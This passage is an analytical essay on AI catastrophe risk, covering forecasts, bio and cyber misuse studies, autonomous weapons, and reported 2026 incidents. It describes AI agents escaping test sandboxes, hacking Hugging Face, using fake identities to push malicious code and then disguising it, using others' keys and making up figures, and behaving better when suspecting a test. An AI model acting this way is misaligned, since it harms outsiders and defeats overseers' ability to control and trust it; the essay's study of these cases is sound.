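Aryeh Englander makes a similar point in a comment on the 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Englander asks how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, and he thinks the policies should also do good if the risk is high.

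A decision implies something about the probability even when nobody mentions one. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion a year and would remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. The rule pays for itself if the yearly chance of the disaster is above

$10 billion / (0.1 × $10 trillion) = 1%

A minister who rejects the rule because of its cost is acting as though the chance is below 1%. Writing the number down at least lets other people dispute it. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly answer that the "tenth" in this calculation is as much of a guess as the probability would be.

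Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, also argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for policy. In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), Shapira more bluntly accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something and doesn't need a set of past cases. But Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can give probabilities to unique events. They deny that these particular beliefs have enough support to justify limiting anyone's freedom.

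*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* offers them some support from a Bayesian perspective. It describes two perfectly rational thinkers who start from different concepts, so that doom through misaligned goals is the simplest prediction for one but a complicated one for the other. Current data can't settle which set of concepts is better, so both can reason faultlessly and still give different probabilities. On this view, a p(doom) is legitimate as a personal belief, but other people have little reason to adopt it.

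The disagreement narrows when forecasters turn to smaller harms. Harford likes the AIRO forecasts because they include observable losses of money and life, from which we might learn something about the larger risks. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting AI's effects on jobs or military spending, provided the question measures something real. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

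### How much risk would be worth taking

Economists can also ask how large a risk people should accept. Growiec and Prettner imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity and must choose between two futures. In one, AI never takes over and consumption grows by 1.75% a year, as it has in the past. In the other, AI runs the economy and consumption grows by 30% a year, but there is a probability p that the AI is misaligned and everyone dies at once.

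If W₀ is the total value of the safe future, W₁ that of the fast one when it goes well, and extinction counts as zero, the planner should gamble only if (1 − p) × W₁ is greater than W₀. The largest acceptable risk is therefore

p = 1 − W₀/W₁

The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number called θ, and Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic. With future well-being discounted by 3% a year, their results are:

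| θ | Largest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

The drop from 45% to 0.28% is so steep because of the formula for the value of consuming an amount C:

u(C) = (C^(1 − θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

In the formula, C is consumption as a multiple of the bare minimum, at which life is worth no more than death. When θ is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, which rises without limit as C grows. When θ is 1.5, its value can never exceed 2. Working backwards from the published results suggests that present consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum, which already gives a value of 1.99. Even enormous growth can then add less than half a percent to the value of any year, which is too little to justify much risk of losing all future years.

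The 0.28% therefore depends heavily on the assumed minimum level of consumption. If people now consume 50 times the minimum instead of 47,000 times, and everything else is unchanged, the largest acceptable risk rises to about 9%. Growiec and Prettner test many values of θ, of growth and of the discount rate, and they warn that applying this formula to the survival of humanity is "uncharted territory". But their reported results don't vary the minimum or include the possibility that AI saves lives by curing diseases or preventing wars, which would make the gamble more attractive.

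They also ask what the planner would pay for safety if nobody could stop AI development. With θ at 1, which makes the planner unusually willing to gamble, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year. No society would pay that, but the figure is so far above present spending that their main conclusion, that the world spends far too little on AI safety, would probably hold even if the model changed a lot.

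A limit of 0.28% is lower than most published estimates of the danger, including the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100. For anyone who accepts the model's main setting, a true risk of 3% or 20% would be far too high, so the difference between them hardly matters. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the model starts with an AI takeover, which they expect audits, access limits and slow institutions to prevent.

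## AI as a weapon in human hands

Growiec and Prettner's model concerns an AI takeover, but an AI that always obeys could still help a person to kill. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* gives reasons to fear such a tool. AI may speed up the invention of dangerous technologies and put them within reach of more people. It may also reduce the number of workers a large project needs, which would make a massacre easier to carry out because few people are willing to work on one. But AI should speed up work on defences too, and these arguments give little idea of how large the danger is, which researchers have tried to measure in biology.

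### Biological attacks

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates made in 2025 by 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again under various assumptions about AI. The table's last column, which is not from the institute, shows the ten-year risk if each yearly risk stayed constant.

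| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

The safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in the third row. AI companies would have to keep their most advanced models private and protect them against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's restrictions. Companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to screen customers and orders. Screening works whichever model the customer used. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and biosecurity experts gave them "tempered praise", according to *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* in the news digest Homeland Security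 Newswire.

Most of the experts didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, their answers therefore imply a yearly risk of 1.5%. Yet when the institute later asked 77 other forecasters and experts about a similar outbreak, the median estimate was still 0.3%. Perhaps the second group thought the test mattered less, or perhaps the first had assumed that other things would also have changed by the time AI passed it.

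Doing well on a test is also different from working in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments, who worked on difficult problems on a computer for up to 13 hours each. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times) reports that on the virologists' test, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own.

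The advantage largely disappeared when people had to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models with their safety filters off. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three main tasks, which together modelled the production of a virus, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

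The trial had too few successes to rule out a moderate benefit. Combining the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful source.

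One explanation is that laboratory work takes practical skill that people can't get from text. Another is that the models gave bad advice. Homeland Security Newswire lists a later analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND, which found that the models were frequently wrong. The second explanation is less reassuring, because better models can correct bad advice more easily than they can make up for a lack of practical skill. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so it is weak evidence about those available at the end of 2026. It may also have tested the wrong people, since *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they ask better questions and can judge the answers.

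The trial's results surprised most forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the 77 people in the second group had predicted that 27% of the novices with AI would succeed, but only 5.2% did. The virologists' median prediction was 40%, the furthest from the result, while the superforecasters' was 16%. After learning the results, the group lowered its median estimate for a large outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. It would have raised the estimate to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. So forecasters expected AI to be useful in the laboratory too early, even though they had underestimated how soon it would pass the virology test.

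None of these experiments measures how many people want to cause an epidemic. David Manheim, the founder of a non-profit that works on such risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. Most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the skill to make a biological weapon. Amodei fears that AI will supply the skill. Nobody has publicly documented an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself, as Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* points out, so for now the danger in biology comes from what people might do.

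### Computer attacks

A cyberattack needs no laboratory, so advice from AI is much closer to the finished weapon. Anthropic's Mythos model is so good at exploiting software flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected partners, to help them secure the most important programs. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) describes Fable as a version of Mythos with extra restrictions that make it suitable for the public.

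Anthropic released Fable 5 widely in June 2026. That same week, on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complying meant switching off both models for all customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of American export controls on a particular advanced AI model.

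The government worried that a jailbreak, reportedly found by Amazon, could give Fable's users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it essentially meant asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Programmers ordinarily make the same request, but a flaw found for repair can also be used to break into the program, and the model can't easily determine which use the person intends.

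In MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, Anthropic argues that the same standard would stop nearly every new model from leading companies. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a fair legal process based on technical facts. The government soon let selected organisations use Mythos again and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. It also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners.

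Even before the order, the LEAP forecasters disagreed about what Anthropic's caution meant. Some expected governments to restrict AI soon, and they saw the decision to hold back Mythos as evidence that dangerous abilities had arrived. Others told the Forecasting Research Institute that governments have less reason to step in if companies restrain themselves.

It is also uncertain whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel members who expected high losses from cybercrime thought AI would help attackers more, because old computer systems and human habits would remain easy to exploit.

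Finding more flaws can still make computers safer if owners repair them before anyone attacks, as they have done with flaws found by fuzzers. A software company that gets Mythos a few months before criminals have something similar can use the time for repairs. Attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws that become public, but from each public flaw they can learn where to look on any computer whose owner hasn't installed the repair.

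### Weapons that select their targets

In military weapons, people may leave more of the killing to the machine. Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* ("Who decides to fire?") uses drones to explain how the International Committee of the Red Cross distinguishes autonomous weapons from those a person fires. In one example, AI flies a drone to an area, but a human operator watches its camera feed, picks the target and decides to fire. With an autonomous weapon, a person switches the system on, and it then selects a target and attacks. That person may know that it is looking for tanks, but not which tank it will hit or when.

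A landmine is a crude example of the same thing, since the soldier who lays it doesn't know who will step on it. The soldier is still responsible for laying it, just as a commander is responsible for sending out an autonomous weapon. But the commander approves a type of target for a given area and period, and the situation can change after that. A soldier who drops his rifle and surrenders gains legal protection within seconds, but the weapon may not recognise that he is surrendering.

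The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects nobody can predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target, the area and the time, and require an effective way to switch the weapon off. These limits would make the commander's original decision more specific and leave less to the machine.

On 21 November 2026, the 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to draw up international rules on "killer robots" over the next two years. They left open whether the rules will be legally binding and did not commit in advance to prohibiting any type of weapon. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The opponents argue that existing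 humanitarian law is enough. Because the convention works by consensus, a single member can block a decision. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the members agreed to "develop" the rules because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate".

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the decision a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN committee the month before. Some observers want to move the talks outside the convention to avoid the veto. That could produce a treaty sooner, but the treaty might not include the countries whose weapons matter most.

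AI companies also have some say in this. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop working with the company, and the defence secretary declared it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic has sued in response. A company's refusal can't determine who controls such weapons if an army can buy a model from someone else.

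### Why the MIT panel's numbers are so high

A panel of 272 experts convened by MIT and the University of Queensland gave far higher probabilities than those in the epidemic study (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Between rounds, they saw one another's answers and reasons and could change their own answers.

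The experts rated 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more, assuming that governments and companies take no extra precautions. Their average for weapons and cyberattacks, meaning people deliberately using AI to attack, was 21%, falling to 12% with affordable precautions. The average for dangerous capabilities, a separate category that includes misuse, accidents and AI pursuing the wrong goals, was 21.5%. The two categories' ratings are too close, and the categories overlap too much, to show whether the experts worried more about people misusing AI or about AI itself.

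Weapons and cyberattacks were also the most common answer when every expert picked three top concerns. The 26.8% who chose them were about twice the 12.5% each risk would have received if the experts had spread their choices evenly.

The table shows how much the definition of disaster varies between studies. The LEAP rows use the median expert's answers, and the epidemic study counts disasters with or without AI.

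| Study | What counts | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, weapons and cyberattacks | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society | Five years to 2030 | 21% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, epidemics | Over 100,000 deaths | 2028 only | 0.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | AI kills over 10% of humanity, about 800 million people | By 2030 | 0.08% with slow AI progress, 1% with rapid |
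| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2031 | About 16% |

The MIT panel's threshold for deaths is 800 times lower than LEAP's threshold for a global catastrophe. An attack that killed 2 million people would count only for the panel, while any attack that killed 800 million would count for both. If the same people answered both questions consistently, they would therefore give the panel's threshold a probability at least as high as LEAP's. The panel would also count a cyberattack that killed no one but shut down banks and cost $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues make the same point about deaths when comparing their results with forecasting tournaments.

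But the threshold can't explain the whole difference, because the estimate in the last row of the table uses a much lower death threshold, covers AI harm of any kind and is still below 21%. The panel's figures may be higher partly because it could also count intangible harm, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Its figures are also means, which a few very worried experts can pull up, while LEAP's are medians. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers, especially about the risks they specialise in.

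The categories also overlap, so MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the 18 figures. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside dangers like nuclear war and pandemics. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton and Bengio. Signatories didn't have to agree on where the danger would come from, so people who feared terrorists with AI could sign it along with those who feared an AI takeover.

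Eisikovits (2023), a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, objected in *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb* to comparing the dangers of AI with those of nuclear weapons and pandemics. He noted that nuclear weapons probably killed more than 200,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Covid-19 almost 7 million worldwide. He thought AI was nowhere near able to do such damage, because it carried out specific tasks, couldn't plan towards large goals and lacked independent access to enough infrastructure. He worried more that people who leave their decisions to algorithms would gradually lose the ability to judge for themselves.

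Comparing death tolls is a weak argument because it sets past harm against possible future harm. In July 1945, nuclear weapons hadn't killed anyone in war either. His description of AI was reasonable in 2023, but agents now carry out long tasks, and businesses connect them to their own infrastructure. More importantly, he was responding to stories in which a machine causes a disaster while pursuing its own task, such as making paper clips. A person who uses AI to make a weapon supplies the goal and the plan, so the AI doesn't need the broad judgement he thought it lacked.

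AI might make harm possible on the scale of nuclear weapons. The epidemic study's threshold of 100,000 deaths is about half the toll of the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and a serious pandemic can kill far more. AI also creates rivalry between states, as nuclear weapons do. A country that gives up autonomous weapons has to trust its enemies to do the same, which helps explain why major military powers resisted binding rules in Geneva. The MIT panel estimated a 16.6% chance that competition between AI developers or states would lead to catastrophe by 2030.

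AI models and nuclear weapons differ most in how easily people can copy them. Every new bomb needs more enriched uranium or plutonium, and governments can inspect a uranium plant. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI lacks this kind of bottleneck. Anyone who has downloaded an AI model can copy the file in minutes, and governments can't recall every copy. Export controls therefore suit a model like Mythos, which customers reach through Anthropic's own computers, much better than one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

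AI is also part of everyday life. Anthropic complained that the June order had withdrawn a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", most of whom presumably had no harmful purpose. A closer comparison would be nuclear technology as a whole, which includes power stations and cancer treatment as well as bombs. Even then, AI is more directly useful for defence, because a model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help to fix it, while a warhead may deter an attack but can't repair the target's weak points.

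The comparison with nuclear weapons works better for biological attacks than for computer attacks. Someone who wants to make a virus still needs materials and a laboratory, so governments can monitor sales of synthetic DNA much as they monitor uranium. A computer attack may need only a copy of a model and an internet connection.

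## The 2026 incidents and the extinction warnings that followed

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked other people's computers although nobody had told them to. OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each disclosed cases, and in September several well-known researchers warned that AI could kill everyone or escape human control.

The incidents can be read as software pursuing its task too literally in a badly secured test, or as AI systems choosing harmful means that nobody had asked for. Both readings can be true of the same case, but they call for different remedies. Securing the tests would deal with the first problem, but the second would remain when the systems were in ordinary use.

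### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during an internal test of hacking ability, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

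The agents got round both restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they mostly ran on an unreleased research model and used software flaws to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. On 10 July they began breaking into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test. By then, the agents had also taken control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

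Much of this is consistent with a badly secured test. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it puts on its public products, and it wasn't running its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI says the current version of that monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

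The agents also misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them. Most had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they had read the test's published code and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so days of hacking gained them nothing.

But the agents' reasoning supports the other reading. One wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and the group continued. Another paused over a similar worry, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." All of these agents were in the same badly secured test, so the security failures don't fully explain why some went ahead. OpenAI also found that a training run behind the research model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. This pattern,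 which Christiano described in his lectures, began before the test.

Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access for what they called the "swarm". This looks like instrumental convergence, but all the tasks were about hacking, where passwords are useful, so it is weak evidence about agents that do other work, such as running a steelworks.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand what was happening. This resembles the bungling that Soares predicted. Afterwards, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models and put its largest planned run on hold, which is closer to the reaction Carlsmith expected.

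### Mythos 5 and the fake accounts

A week later, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a different problem. It had run a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times with seven models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

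In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and suggest changes to. It used several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and UK AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

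UK AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from anything. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. All this supports the view that the test was at fault, but in other runs agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

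The agent's beliefs are harder to establish. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes the agent's reasoning at different points in the attack. At first it ruled out one method because causing real-world harm was "completely off the table". It then wavered on whether it was in a simulation, and eventually continued the attack after concluding that "the consequences are genuine".

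### Replaying the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) tested how much these beliefs mattered. Agents on long tasks work from a running summary of what they have done. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the attack.

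With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. If it had attacked only because it mistook a stranger for part of the exercise, the attack rate should have fallen with more evidence.

An explicit order had much more effect. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. It mostly obeyed the prohibition, as a tool should, but without one, facts about the victim made no difference. That is a serious weakness in an agent, because nobody can list in advance everything it shouldn't do.

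Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer wasn't real. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found, from any model, supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training puts too much weight on finishing tasks, though they admit their evidence about the cause is indirect. The replay was itself a simulation, so a model that noticed this would have been right that nobody could get hurt.

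To find out whether the incident was a fluke, they also tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four in 1% or fewer. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of samples it stated in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 also stood out in Anthropic's own replay, where it began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

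### Better behaviour or better guessing

Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also more often raised the possibility that somebody was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of samples. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

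The same doubt applies to a measure Anthropic published in November. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, but compared with other recent Claude models, it also more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

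A simple calculation shows how much suspicion would be needed to explain the whole fall. Suppose Mythos 5.2 never misbehaves when it suspects a test and otherwise misbehaves as often as Mythos 5. If s is the share of scenarios in which it suspects a test, then

0.39 × (1 − s) = 0.031

which gives s ≈ 92%. That sounds too high to be realistic, but in a separate UK AISI test, described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. The fall could therefore be a real improvement, an effect of suspicion or a mixture.

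### Claude on real websites

On 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins involving Claude. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that an outside company had built the tests and that Claude was told it had no internet access when, by mistake, it did. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

The earliest of the four incidents, from January, is perhaps the best example of a faulty test. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the machine it was supposed to attack, which made the task impossible. It tried to quit eight times and couldn't. It then attacked a stranger's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. Even so, a careful person in a hacking contest would have checked whose machine it was. The possibility that it belonged to an outsider came up in only 1% of the model's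 reasoning steps, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported milder cases, some on the websites of US government agencies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Claude ran commands through a software flaw, submitted forms and bypassed limits on access to public data. Anthropic said the real-world effects were minimal. The White House called the same events "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems".

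The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it sent the Philadelphia police a tip from someone who supposedly remembered seeing a person matching the description, although the page described no suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the instructions barred logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was filling in sample text and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The model probably took its task too literally, but the tip could still have wasted a detective's time.

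Other cases fit that explanation less well. Anthropic says that in most of them Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Mythos 5 twice obtained public data without paying the required fee, once while a researcher at the company was just using it for work. OpenAI has reported a similar case outside a hacking test. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, a model asked to find earnings figures used other people's access keys without permission, and when that failed, it made up the figures.

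Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people have lumped together cases with different causes. He thinks the cases had a lack of monitoring in common. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* agrees that testing has to improve but points out that models in ordinary use also have internet access. Monitoring could have cut most of these incidents short, but it wouldn't have changed what the agents tried to do. In nearly every case, people set the goal and the system chose the harmful means. That makes these systems agents in the engineering sense, but it doesn't show that they had goals of their own, as Harari's knife would have.

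### Four statements in September

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and added his own estimate. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes both men at length, along with Hinton's answer on BBC *Newsnight* that week. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) includes Christiano's statement.

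| Speaker | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None; says AI's builders believe it "could" happen |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | Above 10% |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Christiano | "Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | "The very near term" | None; "meaningful risk" |

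Hubinger thinks present chatbots pose a low risk of extinction. He fears a superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves, and he wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align one. The summer's incidents therefore support his estimate only indirectly. They suggest that training doesn't reliably teach models where to stop, but they provide little evidence about whether a later system could defeat humanity.

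His estimate is far higher than those of most forecasters. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 2% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 0.88%, according to a Bloomberg article carried by the Greek news site Insider.gr. Hubinger's figure is at least five times the experts', even though it covers a deadlier outcome and less than half the time. He may know things about unreleased models that the panel doesn't, but the self-selection that Narayanan and Kapoor suspect among AI researchers may also apply to him.

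Hinton's answer adds less support than it seems to, because he told the BBC in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Scribner reports that a month earlier he had given 10–20% on CNN and said that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". He can consistently call 10% reasonable, since that means only that he sees no good grounds for ruling it out.

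### How the press changed the number

Coxon's "by the end of the decade" means roughly 2030, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" means roughly 2036. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes Hubinger correctly but a few lines later gives his estimate as a greater than 10% chance that AI destroys us "by 2030". If the danger were the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years would be 1 − 0.9^0.43, or about 4.4%, by the end of 2030. On that assumption, the mistake more than doubles the risk for the years up to 2030. Hubinger may well expect most of the danger later, because he is worried about systems that don't exist yet.

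Some reports also attributed Hubinger's figure to Coxon, whose warning included a date but no percentage. The mistake is easy to make from Scribner's article, which opens with researchers' warning about the next decade and then quotes Coxon, calling him "Anthropic's Jacob Coxon" although he had just left the company.

The figure also lost its "greater than" sign. Hubinger had set a minimum, but the statement Hinton endorsed was a plain 10%, and Scribner described the warning as a "non-zero chance". Nearly everyone in this debate accepts a non-zero chance, including people who think the danger is tiny.

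The headline of Chivers's article presents Christiano and others as reaffirming a warning of human extinction, but Christiano's quoted words are about loss of control. Under his 2023 estimates, many people could survive an AI takeover. He may also think extinction is likely, but the quotation doesn't show that.

### Calls to slow down, and suspicions of marketing

Company leaders mostly accepted that there was a problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already told Axios that with models becoming superhuman in many ways, "we are just sailing in unknown waters". After Coxon's resignation, Altman told staff that he was open to slowing development. On 12 September, Amodei published a call for the industry to slow down and let independent organisations evaluate its models. A few days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the industry had not solved alignment and wasn't monitoring its models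 well enough to keep scaling them up at the same pace.

Critics suspected the companies were advertising. Shendruk considers it "a safe bet" that somebody benefits when insiders warn of extinction, and worries that such warnings distract from harms already happening, such as fraud with faked videos. AI Central's *Profitable Panic* argues that each incident looks minor on inspection and that the leading companies gain from warning loudest about the danger. It also points out that OpenAI kept all its products running while it paused training. Obsolete had complained earlier that OpenAI's first report on Hugging Face seemed intended as much to promote its models' hacking skills as to inform the public.

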